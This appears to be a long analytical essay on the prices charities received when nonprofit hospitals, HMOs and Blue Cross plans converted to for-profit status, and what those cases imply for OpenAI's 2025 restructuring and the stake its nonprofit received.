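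The discount also depended on religion. Religious hospitals gave discounts to religious buyers but not to secular nonprofits, while secular hospitals gave discounts to both. Some of these groups were small. Gertler and Kuan's published 2009 version, *Does It Matter Who Your Buyer Is?*, again found that nonprofit buyers paid less than companies for hospitals owned by like-minded nonprofits, but paid the same as companies when the hospital was for-profit.

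The economists interpret the discount as money that sellers gave up to protect their mission. A hospital may accept less from a buyer that it trusts to treat poor patients or refuse to perform abortions, because it can't easily put every such commitment in a contract. In 1995 Venice Hospital in Florida turned down Columbia/HCA and sold to Bon Secours, a nonprofit whose culture and charitable mission appealed to the board.

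Boards may also bargain badly, or prefer buyers who will keep the current managers. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025), in *Control Without Ownership*, found that nonprofit hospital systems have about 20 directors on average, compared with nine at for-profit systems of similar size. The nonprofits' independent directors are usually unpaid and have less experience in health care or finance. Chief executives and directors also leave at a much higher rate after a takeover, which gives them a reason to care who the buyer is. But weak boards would not explain why religious hospitals gave discounts only to religious buyers, so the mission probably accounts for at least part of the discount.

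A discount to another charity is less worrying than a discount to a company because the money stays in charitable use. But Sloan and colleagues warned that the buyer might spend the money on its own managers, use it to benefit people in another town, or later become a for-profit itself. In their most extreme case, Wake County wanted to avoid a for-profit owner, so it transferred a hospital system worth roughly $400 million to a new nonprofit. In return, it received little more than a guarantee of $159 million of county debt and a promise to treat poor patients. Meeting those obligations cost far less than the hospital earned. Attorneys general who examine only sales to companies will miss some of the lowest prices.

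### Health plans that sold to their own managers

The gaps were far larger when HMOs converted in the 1980s. A co-director of Consumers Union's West Coast office, in a 1996 article in The American Prospect, compared four HMOs' valuations at conversion with their later market values. The first two were in California.

| Health plan | Value at conversion | Later market value | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
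| FHP | $38 million | $135 million two years later | 3.6 times |
| PacifiCare | $360,000 in 1984 | $45 million within a year | 125 times |
| Greater Delaware Valley Health Care | $100,000 in 1984 | $20 million in 1986 | 200 times |
| Group Health Plan of Greater St. Louis | $4 million in 1985 | $40 million in 1986 | 10 times |

Consumers Union had campaigned on this issue for more than 12 years and had reason to choose striking examples. Four cases are also too few to show what happened to the average plan. A 1985 television investigation in San Francisco found that at least 124 HMOs had converted in about a year and a half, according to a summary by IRE, an organization of investigative reporters. The investigation also found another apparent bargain, in which an HMO's president had bought it for $9 million less than it was worth.

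The plans' valuation methods made low prices likely. Some regulators counted only physical property, although an HMO's most valuable assets may be its name, its contracts with doctors and its list of members. According to the Consumers Union article, most valuations also used neither stock market prices nor competing bids.

Managers often had a personal interest in a low price. FHP's management, for example, bought the plan in 1985. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Health Net’s Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire* that the conversion went through even though Consumers Union criticized the price and California's attorney general challenged it in court.

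Health Net, California's second-largest HMO, shows what a rival offer could do. In 1991 its managers proposed to buy it for $108 million, a value the accounting firm Ernst & Young had calculated under the state regulator's guidelines. The price was about two and a half times Health Net's earnings of $42.6 million the year before. The managers argued that the business was risky, and it had lost $60 million over 1987 and 1988. But they would put in only $1.5 million themselves, and Health Net would pay the rest to a new charity from its own income over 15 years.

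The managers had filed their plan with the regulator in March without announcing it. When the details came out in late May, other companies quickly made offers. The insurer Pacific Mutual bid $135 million, the investment group Shamrock bid $200 million, and the hospital company Humana bid $225 million, more than double the managers' price. The managers said such offers would burden Health Net with debt and force it to cut jobs and services, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net*. That might have been a reason to prefer their plan, but it didn't show that Health Net was worth only $108 million.

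California's regulator rejected the valuation. Health Net never accepted an outside bid, but it eventually agreed to give a new foundation $300 million in cash and 80 percent of the company's shares. By 1996 these assets were worth $800 million to $900 million, according to The American Prospect. Even under the improved terms, 33 executives bought the other 20 percent for $1.5 million, and their shares were worth about $315 million four years later.

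The executives' gain makes the regulator's valuation error look larger than it was, because when a company has large debts, a small change in its value greatly changes the value of its shares. If a company worth $310 million owes $300 million, its shares are worth $10 million. If the company's value then rises by 10 percent, to $341 million, the shares are worth $41 million. But a charity that understands this should ask for more of the shares or a higher price for them, since the company takes on much of the debt to pay the charity.

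Gertler and Kuan cite an even larger jump from Goddeeris and Weisbrod's *Why Not For-Profit?* Public scrutiny set off a bidding war for a nonprofit, and its price rose fifteenfold. They treat the case as evidence that two competing bidders are enough to prevent a low price. It equally shows the risk of having only one bidder, since the charity would have received less than 7 percent of the final price if nobody else had noticed the deal.

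### Why hospitals and health plans gave different results

Competition probably explains most of the difference. Large chains wanted to buy hospitals, and a bank could look up what dozens of similar ones had sold for. At least seven companies competed to buy Upstate. Even an inexperienced board could get a fair price if several buyers wanted its hospital and each knew what the others would pay. The early HMOs had few comparable sales, and their managers could often arrange to buy them before anyone else knew they were for sale.

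The price also depends on who the buyer is. When an outside company buys a hospital, the managers usually know more about the business than the buyer does, and they have some reason to use that knowledge to get a good price. But if the managers are buying the organization themselves, they gain from a low price, and an appraiser who relies on their forecasts may undervalue it even if the calculation is correct.

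The two groups also measured different things. Sloan and colleagues estimated what buyers could expect to earn, while Consumers Union compared the original price with a later market value. During this period, managed care, the system of cost control that HMOs offered, was growing at the hospitals' expense. In Tennessee, hospitals earned lower profits where HMOs had more of the market. This trend made earlier prices look too high for hospitals and too low for HMOs, even where they had been fair at the time.

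That trend could not plausibly explain PacifiCare's 125-fold increase in less than a year or the doubling of bids for Health Net within weeks. Health Net is the better evidence, because its business hardly changed between the managers' offer and Humana's, and the difference was that other buyers knew about the deal by then.

### What a later rise in price proves

A company's later market value can be higher than a fair sale price, partly because investors expect some return for taking a risk. A company that sells new shares also receives cash, which increases its value without taking anything from the charity. If PacifiCare had raised half of its $45 million value from new investors, the rest would still have been more than 60 times the original price. For a plan like FHP, however, the new money could explain a large part of the rise.

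Luck matters too, but there is a limit to how much it can explain. Leaving aside investors' expected return, a fair price is the probability-weighted average of an asset's possible later values. An asset with a fair price of $1 therefore can't have more than a one-in-ten chance of being worth $10, because a one-in-ten chance of $10 is already worth $1. By the same reasoning, if the prices were fair, the chance of a rise like FHP's was at most 28 percent, and the chance of one like PacifiCare's was at most 0.8 percent.

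Even a 0.8 percent chance of rising that much by luck matters if more than a hundred plans converted and a critic picked the most extreme. But the chance could be that high only if nearly every plan resembled a lottery ticket, worthless unless it won. PacifiCare was an operating business, so a bad valuation explains its low price much more easily than luck does.

An AI lab is closer to a lottery ticket. In the earlier scenario example, the nonprofit's claim had a 1 percent chance of paying $4,550 billion and an average payment of $60.5 billion. Selling the claim for that average would have been fair given what anyone could have known at the time. But if the best outcome then occurred, the buyers would collect 75 times what they paid, and critics would call the sale a scandal. If the nonprofit had sold the claim for only $5 billion, it would have accepted less than a tenth of the claim's value,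 but the sale would most likely look clever afterwards because the claim had a 69 percent chance of paying nothing.

A rise or fall in an AI lab's value after a conversion proves little by itself about whether the charity was underpaid. Better evidence is what people knew and offered at the time, including internal forecasts, rival bids and the terms on which investors were buying shares in the same months. If a regulator wants people to be able to judge the price later, it should make the company keep those records.

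Payment in shares protects a charity if appraisers undervalue the company, but not if the charity receives too few shares. Health Net's foundation benefited when the company turned out to be worth far more than the appraisers had thought, whereas a charity that takes only cash gets nothing from a later rise.

### Which of them an AI lab resembles

An AI lab is much more like Health Net than like a Carolina hospital. It is growing quickly and has few comparable companies, and in a recapitalization its nonprofit bargains mainly with existing investors and employees. We can learn very little about such a deal from the reassuring hospital studies, because their results depended on outside buyers, which an AI lab's nonprofit may not have.

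The comparison with OpenAI has limits. Health Net's managers tried to buy most of the company with $1.5 million of their own money, while OpenAI's investors had put in billions of dollars and negotiated their terms with the company over several years. Funding rounds had also given OpenAI a public valuation, so nobody could have converted it at a price like PacifiCare's $360,000. The greater danger in a recapitalization is that the nonprofit will get too small a share of the company, not that everyone will undervalue the company. A funding round offers little protection against that because it prices only the new investors' shares.

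Publicity alone can't produce a second bidder, which is what kept hospital prices reasonable. It helped Health Net's charity because it attracted offers that a regulator could take seriously. The press and two attorneys general also followed OpenAI's conversion, and Elon Musk's group made a rival bid. But that bid came without evidence of financing, and OpenAI's nonprofit had good reasons not to sell its control to anyone.

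The discounts in sales between nonprofits suggest one legitimate reason for an AI charity to accept less money. If hospital boards gave up 43 percent of the price to preserve a mission, a lab's nonprofit might reasonably take fewer shares in return for strong powers over safety. But the hospitals could compare offers from companies with offers from other nonprofits to see roughly what they were giving up. A lab's nonprofit would need an estimate of its full financial claim to know what it was giving up in return for those powers.

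Pushing for a fair price is also less risky for regulators with a successful lab than with a struggling hospital. Six of the ten Carolina hospitals had apparently faced closure. Lewellen and colleagues found that stricter state oversight reduced takeovers of nonprofit hospitals, and that some poorly performing hospitals closed as a result. An attorney general who holds out for another $10 million may therefore leave a town without a hospital. OpenAI warned of harm to its mission if it could not issue ordinary shares. But investors who are eager to buy into a company have a lot to lose if the deal fails, and a regulator can use that to get the charity a larger share.

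## How regulators won larger payments from health insurers

Doctors and hospitals began founding Blue Cross and Blue Shield health plans in the 1930s, under charitable charters, to insure anyone who wanted coverage. In 1994 the plans' national association changed its rules to let members become for-profit companies, and many soon converted, merged or sold themselves. As the public's share, California's health foundations received about $3.2 billion and Nevada's received $1.5 million, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*. Officials in both states at first let the deals through without securing the charitable assets. When California's officials changed their minds, the insurer still needed their approval for its plans, but Nevada's assets had already left the state.

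### Where the leverage comes from

An official who can refuse a deal can ask for something in return for approving it. In July 2004, California's insurance commissioner, John Garamendi, refused to approve the insurer Anthem's merger with WellPoint, the successor to Blue Cross of California. According to American Medical News (2004), Anthem raised its offer for health programs in the state from more than $100 million to $265 million. Garamendi then dropped his opposition. Georgia's commissioner, who had approved the merger in June, withdrew his approval because his state would get nothing, then restored it once Anthem agreed to contribute there too (KFF Health News' *Anthem-WellPoint Merger Finalized After Deal To Give Georgia Funds for Rural Health*).

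Both companies were already for-profit, so neither state was recovering charitable assets. The size of the payments depended on the commissioners' power to refuse approval, so it may be more or less than the public is owed. The $265 million total also overstated the value of Anthem's commitment, because Anthem would spend $200 million of it over 20 years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, $10 million a year for 20 years has a present value of only about $85 million.

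A regulator's threat to reject a sale works only if the regulator has the legal authority to carry it out. In 2001 Anthem offered $370 million for Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Kansas, including $180 million for policyholders. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that the sale would raise premiums for individuals and small groups by $248 million over five years. Just before the record closed, Anthem offered $25 million to hold premiums down, which the state's review team called "an insult to the intelligence" of Kansans. The insurance commissioner, Kathleen Sebelius, rejected the sale in February 2002. A judge ruled that she had exceeded her authority, but the state's supreme court upheld her decision in August 2003, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004).

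Regulators can delay approval, which is weaker than refusing it. Delay hurts a company most when a merger agreement or an investor's commitment has an expiry date. OpenAI faced this pressure in 2025, when SoftBank could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed. Delay hurts even without a deadline. Anthem and WellPoint waited more than a year for their last approvals.

If a deal has already closed, the state usually has to threaten a lawsuit. A court could order the company to pay the full value of the assets or rule that the assets were never charitable, so both sides have a reason to settle for less than the full amount.

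Publicity can bring in legislators and rival bidders, as it did for Health Net, but companies use it too. Two days after Kentucky's attorney general sued Anthem over charitable assets in 1997, the company began mailing its policyholders there and buying advertisements that warned of higher premiums if he won. The state's insurance commissioner called the campaign "highly misleading" but took no action. Anthem ran a similar campaign in Connecticut. It eventually settled in both states, though the advertisements may have reduced the amount it paid.

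### Blue Cross of California

In 1992 Blue Cross of California proposed to move about 90 percent of its assets into a new for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sell about 20 percent of WellPoint's shares to the public. Blue Cross called this a "restructuring" and argued that the state's conversion rules did not apply because the nonprofit would continue to exist and would own the other 80 percent. The California Department of Corporations, which regulated HMOs, agreed in December 1992 and required no charitable payment. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers made an argument similar to Blue Cross's.

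Blue Cross's shares would carry ten votes each, which would give its managers about 98 percent of the votes, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The public share sale the following month raised $517 million for just under 20 percent of the business, which gave the state a market price. At that price, the nonprofit's stake was worth a little over $2 billion.

Blue Cross first offered a tiny fraction of that. In August 1993, after talks with Phil Isenberg, who chaired the State Assembly's Judiciary Committee, it agreed to give charities $5 million a year for 20 years. The payments totaled $100 million, but at a 10 percent discount rate they were worth about $43 million, or 2 percent of the stake.

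That same month a new corporations commissioner, Gary Mendoza, asked Blue Cross how it would meet its charitable duties. The state now argued that Blue Cross owed Californians the full value of its assets, including the WellPoint shares. In May 1994, with Mendoza still dissatisfied, Blue Cross offered a foundation 22.5 percent of its WellPoint stake. Later that month it promised to give charities another $100 million that year, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Blue Cross Says It Will Donate $100 Million* (1994). Mendoza welcomed the money as an "interim commitment" and kept negotiating.

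Most later accounts mention only one offer, of $100 million, which makes the company's change in position look more sudden than it was. The two offers of May 1994 were together worth nearly $600 million at the 1993 share price.

In September 1994 Blue Cross gave way on the amount and proposed putting all of the nonprofit's assets, by then over $2 billion, into a foundation. But the foundation would have the old Blue Cross board and could take part in politics. Consumers Union fought the proposal, and one of its leaders wrote a critical account in The American Prospect. Many others wanted the money quickly. At a public meeting in December, a breast cancer survivor urged the state to stop tying up funds for treatment, and a children's hospital described how it had used an earlier Blue Cross gift. Mendoza would not say when he would decide. "Our most important priority is getting it right,"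 he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Foundation Proposal Wins Support* (1994). Delay has a drawback for regulators too, because the people who would benefit from the money have to wait for it.

By early 1995 WellPoint wanted to merge with Health Systems International, the parent of Health Net. This gave Mendoza a second deal to approve, and the state hired the investment bank Bear Stearns to review the financial proposals. A rival insurer, Blue Shield of California, bid $4.5 billion for WellPoint and later $4.8 billion. Blue Cross's 80 percent stake would have been worth $3.84 billion at the higher price, but its directors rejected the bid. *WellPoint, Health Systems Expected to Announce Deal* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) cites a person close to the company who said Blue Shield had no committed financing. It also cites someone familiar with the bid, who said that financing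 would have been easy to arrange and that WellPoint preferred a merger that kept its chief executive, Leonard Schaeffer, in charge. If Blue Shield could have paid, the charities may have missed out on several hundred million dollars.

Mendoza approved the merger on September 8, 1995, along with a plan to give two foundations $1 billion in cash and about $2.3 billion in shares. The merger had to close by December 31 but collapsed two weeks earlier, after the two chief executives fought over their roles. The Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants' Deal Off* reported that this left the charities' funding in doubt, but Mendoza said that Blue Cross still had not met its responsibilities and demanded a new proposal. Isenberg asked him and the attorney general to sue for the full $3.3 billion if necessary.

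In February 1996 WellPoint proposed to reorganize without a merger partner. It would pay every shareholder $10 a share in cash, and the state required Blue Cross to dedicate its entire 80 percent stake in WellPoint to charity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996). The California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation received cash and shares worth over $3.2 billion.

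WellPoint's general counsel later said that the charities had benefited from the company's good performance, and he was partly right, since the stake had been worth about $2 billion in 1993. Governing adds that the company had made political enemies by insulting a key legislative leader and annoying Governor Pete Wilson. But the nonprofit had owned the 80 percent all along, so Mendoza's main achievement was to take it from the managers who had been using it to control a for-profit company and give it to foundations that would spend it on health. The payment did not cripple WellPoint, whose share price had tripled by the time Governing wrote about it a few years later.

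### Payments recovered later

Several other states also let the charitable assets go at first and tried to recover them later. The table draws on Community Catalyst, Governing and Consumer Reports' *Some Examples of Decisions by Courts and Regulators*.

| State | Change that put the assets at risk | Settlement | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Conversion, 1996 | 1998 | $70 million to $80 million, later $124 million |
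| Kansas | Became a mutual, 1992 | 2000 | $75 million |
| Kentucky | Merger with Anthem, 1993 | 1999 | $45 million |
| Ohio | Merger with Anthem, 1995 | 1999 | $28 million |
| Nevada | Merger with Colorado's plan, about 1996 | Not reported | $1.5 million |

In Georgia, the legislature changed the law in 1995 to let the plan convert without setting anything aside. Nine consumer groups sued in 1997, arguing that legislators could not constitutionally give away assets that already belonged to the public. The plan settled the next July and announced on the same day that WellPoint would buy it. The sale probably helped the groups, because it would have been hard to sell a company while a court was deciding who owned it. The foundation's money grew to $124 million after WellPoint raised its offer. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Hospital, Medical, and Dental Service Corporation Charter Conversion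 Study Commission* (1998) estimated that the Georgia plan had kept about $400 million in assets, so the foundation eventually received roughly 31 percent of that.

The Kansas plan had become a mutual company, owned by its policyholders. It asked a court to declare that it owed the public nothing, and the attorney general countersued. In January 2000 the court ruled that the plan's assets had been charitable from the early 1940s until 1969, when the legislature repealed the laws that had created it. Three months later the court added that the ruling covered only net assets, after debts. The plan settled for $75 million that August.

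Kentucky's insurance department had approved the plan's merger with Anthem without considering charitable assets. Three years later, a routine investigation led to questions about how Anthem had used the plan's reserves. Anthem asked the court to dismiss the attorney general's charitable claim without a trial, but the court refused in May 1999, and Anthem settled that December. In Ohio, the attorney general opened an investigation in 1996 into a merger that the state had already approved, and three years later Anthem agreed to pay $28 million.

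Nevada's regulators, including an insurance commissioner who had once worked for Blue Cross, never valued Nevada's plan before Colorado's plan absorbed it. Governing calls the $1.5 million a tiny fraction of the true charitable value, which may be right but can't be confirmed without a valuation. There are also signs that Nevada's plan was weak. It owed Colorado's plan $9.8 million, which Colorado's plan forgave when they merged.

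### Why some states got so much more

Some payments were larger partly because the plans were worth more. California's plan was worth billions, and no settlement could have produced $3.2 billion from Nevada's. Comparing the share of each plan's value that was recovered would be fairer, but most of the smaller plans have no reliable valuation from the time.

Timing matters, but regulators who acted late sometimes still recovered large sums. California also acted after approving the deal, but it had an advantage because the nonprofit still held 80 percent of the company in one block of shares. Missouri's Blue Cross plan had also put most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary. The state's regulators later changed their minds, and a foundation received stock that Governing valued at about $400 million. In Kentucky and Ohio, Anthem had already absorbed the plans. Officials had to work out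 what the plans had been worth years earlier, then get the money from a company that no longer needed their approval.

The plans' legal history reduced several payments. Virginia's Blue Cross plan became a mutual in 1991 and in 1995 proposed giving its policyholders shares and cash worth $1 billion to $1.5 billion. The plan and the attorney general agreed that the public's claim had ended on December 31, 1987, just before the state began taxing the plan's premiums. The plan's surplus on that date was $159 million, and the legislature eventually set the payment at $175 million.

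This treats the public's claim as a repayment of old tax breaks. If the surplus belonged to a charity, the charity should also have received the earnings on it since then. At 8 percent a year, $159 million would have grown to about $294 million by the end of 1995. Counting only the surplus also leaves out the plan's name and customers, which buyers pay for. The Kansas ruling had the same weaknesses and used an even earlier cutoff date.

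A court can also find that a health plan was not a charity. Texas's attorney general sued in 1996 to stop the Texas plan from merging with the Illinois plan, but lost because the court held that the Texas plan was not a charitable corporation. An appeals court agreed in 2003. Weeks later, the attorney general found that a history published by the plan described how it had sought and received charitable donations, but the appeals court refused to reconsider. The merged company had promised only $10 million for children's health insurance, to settle a related dispute.

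The best evidence that a regulator's determination matters comes from California, where the same department asked a company for nothing in 1992 and for everything two years later. The new commissioner was probably the most important difference, although he also had a market price that his predecessor lacked. In Connecticut, the attorney general withdrew from the case because the Blue Cross plan had helped with his lawsuit against tobacco companies. A special attorney general took over, and Anthem paid about $41 million.

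A contract signed before the official review can weaken even a determined regulator's leverage. Colorado had required a foundation in advance, and Anthem opened with an offer of $100 million. But the Colorado plan had already signed a loan agreement with Anthem. Under that agreement, the plan would owe Anthem a $6 million fee plus half the difference in price if it dropped Anthem for a higher bidder. WellPoint offered $266 million but withdrew when the plan would not say whether those terms would apply. Anthem bought the plan for $155 million. If WellPoint's bid had succeeded, Anthem could have collected about $61.5 million, more than half of the extra $111 million. A regulator therefore needs to see such agreements before a charity signs them.

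These explanations are plausible, but about ten cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered. Several of the factors changed together, and many of the accounts come from consumer groups that had campaigned for larger payments.

### Dropped deals and Blue Shield of California

Sometimes a regulator insists on the full value and the company decides not to convert. New Jersey's attorney general concluded that the state's Blue Cross plan was bound by charitable trust law, including cy pres. The plan sued, lost in April 1997 and again on appeal that October, and dropped its conversion. The public received no payment, but the assets stayed in a nonprofit, as CareFirst's did.

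In Louisiana, the directors of the nonprofit Blue Cross plan agreed to sell it to Elevance Health, formerly Anthem. The sale would have created a foundation with $3 billion, close to the amount California recovered. But according to Make It Right, a website that campaigns against abuses by nonprofit health organizations, each director would have received more than $1 million, and they would have controlled the foundation with few restrictions on how it used the money. The companies later dropped the sale. A large payment may do the public little good if the people who negotiated the sale control the money.

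Keeping the assets in a nonprofit helps the public only if the nonprofit uses them for its purpose. California revoked Blue Shield's state tax exemption in 2014, and the decision became public the next year. Blue Shield then held $4.2 billion in reserves, four times what the national association required. Blue Shield's former policy director, Michael Johnson, called it a "$10 billion public asset" that returned only $35 million a year in charitable contributions, according to KFF Health News' *Blue Shield of California Loses Its State Tax Exemption*. He wanted the state to make it convert to a for-profit company and use the proceeds for the public. Blue Shield replied that it limited its net income to 2 percent of revenue and had given its foundation $325 million.

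The state had a chance to settle the question in 2015, when Blue Shield needed approval to buy another health plan for $1.2 billion. In a letter that May, the Greenlining Institute (2015) and other advocates argued that the Department of Managed Health Care had to determine whether Blue Shield held charitable assets. The department approved the purchase in October. In return, Blue Shield permanently gave up its state tax exemption and promised $200 million over ten years for better patient care, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Blue Shield's Deal With Regulators On $1.2-Billion Acquisition Draws Fire*. The $200 million equaled 2 percent of Johnson's estimate, but it was promised in exchange for a single approval, and Blue Shield remained a nonprofit.

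The department later let Blue Shield transfer its ownership, including $5.7 billion in net equity, to a new Delaware corporation. Make It Right reports that this approval accepted Blue Shield's claim that the insurer had no duty to serve the public good. The site argues that tax documents prove the claim false. If the department's position stands, the state has conceded the point on which Mendoza's whole case against Blue Cross depended. Paying taxes may also make Blue Shield's assets harder to recover. Under trust law, charitable assets remain charitable when their holder starts to pay tax, but in Virginia the parties used that change to decide when the public's claim ended.

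### How conversion laws spread, and what they changed

Many of these disputes arose because state law did not say what a converting insurer owed. In North Carolina, the Blue Cross plan hired a former top aide to the governor as its chief lobbyist and sought a bill in 1997 that would have let it convert without paying the public. Health advocates delayed the bill by drawing attention to it. The legislature banned conversions for a year and set up a study commission, which heard from Mendoza, by then a consultant to the North Carolina plan.

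The commission recommended that a foundation receive 100 percent of a converting plan's fair market value. Insurance regulators worried that a large payment would leave the company unable to cover its customers' claims. Martin Eakes, an advocate, had proposed avoiding this problem by letting the company keep all its assets and giving the foundation all its initial stock. The foundation could then sell the shares over several years, so nobody would have to set a price on the day of the conversion.

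By August 1997, 24 states and the District of Columbia had conversion laws. Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, studied how such laws affected hospitals. They scored each state from 0 to 3, with one point each for requiring approval by the attorney general, approval by another state agency, and a "certificate of need", a permit for major health care investments. In a 2023 draft of the paper, they counted 29 changes to state law in 27 states between 1990 and 2020, most of them in the late 1990s. Governors of both parties signed them.

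Nonprofit hospitals were less likely to become for-profit after their state added requirements. Each extra point for a state's requirements lowered for-profit status by about 0.06 standard deviations, or about 1.3 percentage points if, for example, hospitals in the study were for-profit 5 percent of the time. Rules that required only advance notice, public hearings, a nonbinding recommendation or later monitoring had no clear effect.

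Lewellen and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method, comparing nonprofit hospitals with for-profit ones, including hospitals in the same regional market but on opposite sides of a state border. Hospital systems acquired 4.8 percent of for-profit hospitals each year. The rate for similar nonprofits was 1.1 percentage points lower in states with no approval requirement and 3.7 points lower in states with one. Again, requiring only notice made no clear difference.

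The two teams disagree about why states passed the laws. Lewellen and colleagues warn that recent takeovers reportedly prompted many of them, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. Herpfer and colleagues found no sign that the laws responded to waves of conversions. Since both methods lead to the same conclusion, the power to refuse deals probably reduces their number. It seems to work mainly by discouraging buyers from trying, and it discouraged them about equally whether a hospital treated many poor patients or few.

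Neither study measured whether charities got better prices, so neither shows whether conversion laws increased payments. Even if notice and hearings stop few deals, they may raise prices, as publicity did for Health Net.

The research also suggests that regulators should consider more than price. Herpfer and colleagues found that hospitals that converted spent less on emergency rooms and treated fewer patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Emergency visits to nearby nonprofit hospitals rose. A foundation can pay for some of the lost care, but only if the regulator has taken that loss into account.

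A legislature can also weaken protections it once supported. Healthcare Dive reports that in 2023 North Carolina's lawmakers allowed Blue Cross and Blue Shield of North Carolina to move assets into a parent company run by the same executives, despite concerns that the nonprofit could then shift money without proper oversight.

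## What OpenAI's nonprofit received, and whether it was enough

The insurance commissioners who won large payments for the public could veto a deal. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could not veto OpenAI's, but they could sue, and a lawsuit might have lasted longer than OpenAI's investors were willing to wait. After about a year of talks, the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company, a right to more shares if the share price rises far enough, and the power to appoint the company's directors. Whether that was enough depends mostly on what the nonprofit's former claim on OpenAI's profits was worth, and OpenAI has not published an estimate.

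### From a reported $30 billion to 26 percent

OpenAI's December 2024 plan did not include a value for the nonprofit's shares. The next month, the Financial Times reported a figure of about $30 billion, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). That was 19 percent of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation in October 2024, but only 9 percent of the $340 billion valuation at which it was reportedly raising new money.

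In February 2025, Elon Musk's group bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. A week later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fight off an unwanted takeover. Not For Private Gain points out that companies often issue such rights to keep their founders in power. OpenAI's managers therefore had their own reason to let the nonprofit keep its votes, as long as its board was friendly to them.

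Two coalitions wrote to the attorneys general in April with different requests. The April 9 petition, from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the restructuring, value the charitable assets and give them to charities "fully independent of OpenAI". Not For Private Gain mainly asked that the nonprofit keep control of the company. OpenAI could grant the second request much more easily, because the same directors would stay in charge. On May 5 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and no independent charity received the assets.

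OpenAI and Delaware give different accounts of that decision. OpenAI told Bonta that its board had decided after "serious deliberation", talks with civic leaders and engagement with both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice wrote that the change followed "engagement and prompting" by its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and by Bonta. Taylor, the board's chair, later acknowledged that OpenAI had made several changes because of the discussions. The attorneys general probably deserve much of the credit, although the takeover bid had already given OpenAI another reason to keep the nonprofit's votes.

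In its letter of May 15, OpenAI promised the nonprofit a "substantial equity stake" but gave no percentage. The parties settled the percentage in private over the next five months, and the nonprofit received shares worth $100 billion more than the figure reported in January.

Part of that increase came from growth in OpenAI's value, and the rest came from the nonprofit's larger percentage stake. If the January figure meant 19 percent of OpenAI, growth accounts for about $65 billion and the larger stake for about $35 billion. If it meant 9 percent, the split is about $14 billion and $86 billion.

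It is hard to tell who got the nonprofit its larger percentage. Jennings said she had worked in those months to ensure that the nonprofit's interests were well represented, but none of the eight commitments she announced concerns the price. Musk's bid may have had more influence on the percentage, because it made a $30 billion payment hard to defend.

### What each side could threaten

OpenAI badly needed cash. According to leaked accounts summarized by Garfinkle (2026) in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, the company spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13.07 billion in revenue, for an operating loss of about $21 billion. SoftBank was leading a $40 billion funding round, and half of that money depended on the restructuring, including $10 billion of SoftBank's own $30 billion. The $20 billion at risk was almost as much as OpenAI's operating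 loss for the year.

However, SoftBank's threat grew weaker during 2025. SoftBank had negotiated its investment when OpenAI was discussing a valuation of up to $300 billion, and by October investors valued the company at $500 billion. An investor with the right to buy at the old price would have given up a large paper profit by withdrawing.

Microsoft had a stronger position because OpenAI could not change its structure without Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft would have kept its existing rights if the talks had failed. After the deal, it owned about 27 percent of the company, with no limit on its returns.

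OpenAI also reportedly considered leaving California. A move would have cost the state jobs and tax revenue, but probably would not have freed the nonprofit from its duties. Delaware would still have had authority over it, and California could have argued that the nonprofit had built up its assets there. Bonta still seems to have taken the possibility seriously. His first condition was that the nonprofit and the company keep their headquarters in the state, and OpenAI must give him 21 days' notice before moving either. OpenAI was still in San Francisco when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance in September 2026.

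Bonta and Jennings could go to court. Jennings said after the deal that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" if the public's interest required it, in remarks that Not For Private Gain quotes from the Financial Times. In April 2025, Bonta's office had refused to let Musk sue in California's name, which left the decision to sue for the state with Bonta.

A lawsuit was risky for the attorneys general too. It could have driven away OpenAI's investors, which would have reduced the value of the nonprofit's claim, and a judge might have ruled for OpenAI. But delay hurt OpenAI more, and as the company's valuation rose, its investors had more to lose if the deal collapsed. Bonta and Jennings could probably have used this leverage to get the nonprofit a larger share. Judging by the terms they published, they used it mainly to protect the nonprofit's control and its authority over safety.

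The nonprofit could also have refused to sign. OpenAI reports that the nonprofit's board consulted independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. It does not name the advisers or give their conclusions. The vote is weak evidence of a fair price because one of the directors, Sam Altman, was the company's chief executive, and all but one of the nonprofit's directors would also serve on the company's board under the new structure. OpenAI's directors were therefore responsible for both the charity and the business that would benefit from the exchange, while CareFirst's directors had at least negotiated with an outside buyer.

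### The terms of the deal

When the deal closed on October 28, 2025, OpenAI's ownership was as follows. The dollar amounts use the company's valuation of about $500 billion.

| Owner | Share of the company | Value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion |
| Other investors, and current and former employees | 47% | $235 billion |
| Total | 100% | $500 billion |

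The figures agree with each other. Because OpenAI rounded the percentages, each amount could be off by about $2.5 billion.

Not For Private Gain cites a 2023 press report that the nonprofit then owned about 2 percent of the business. That figure left out the nonprofit's right to all profits above the investors' caps, a right it gave up in October 2025. It would therefore be misleading to say that the deal raised the nonprofit's share from 2 percent to 26 percent.

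In partial replacement, the Foundation received a warrant, a right to buy shares in the future at a set price. OpenAI has said that the Foundation can receive shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in October 2040. If OpenAI issued no new shares in the meantime, a tenfold rise would make the company worth $5 trillion. The higher the share price is above the set price on that date, the more shares the Foundation would receive. OpenAI calls the possible gain "significant additional equity" but has not published the number of shares.

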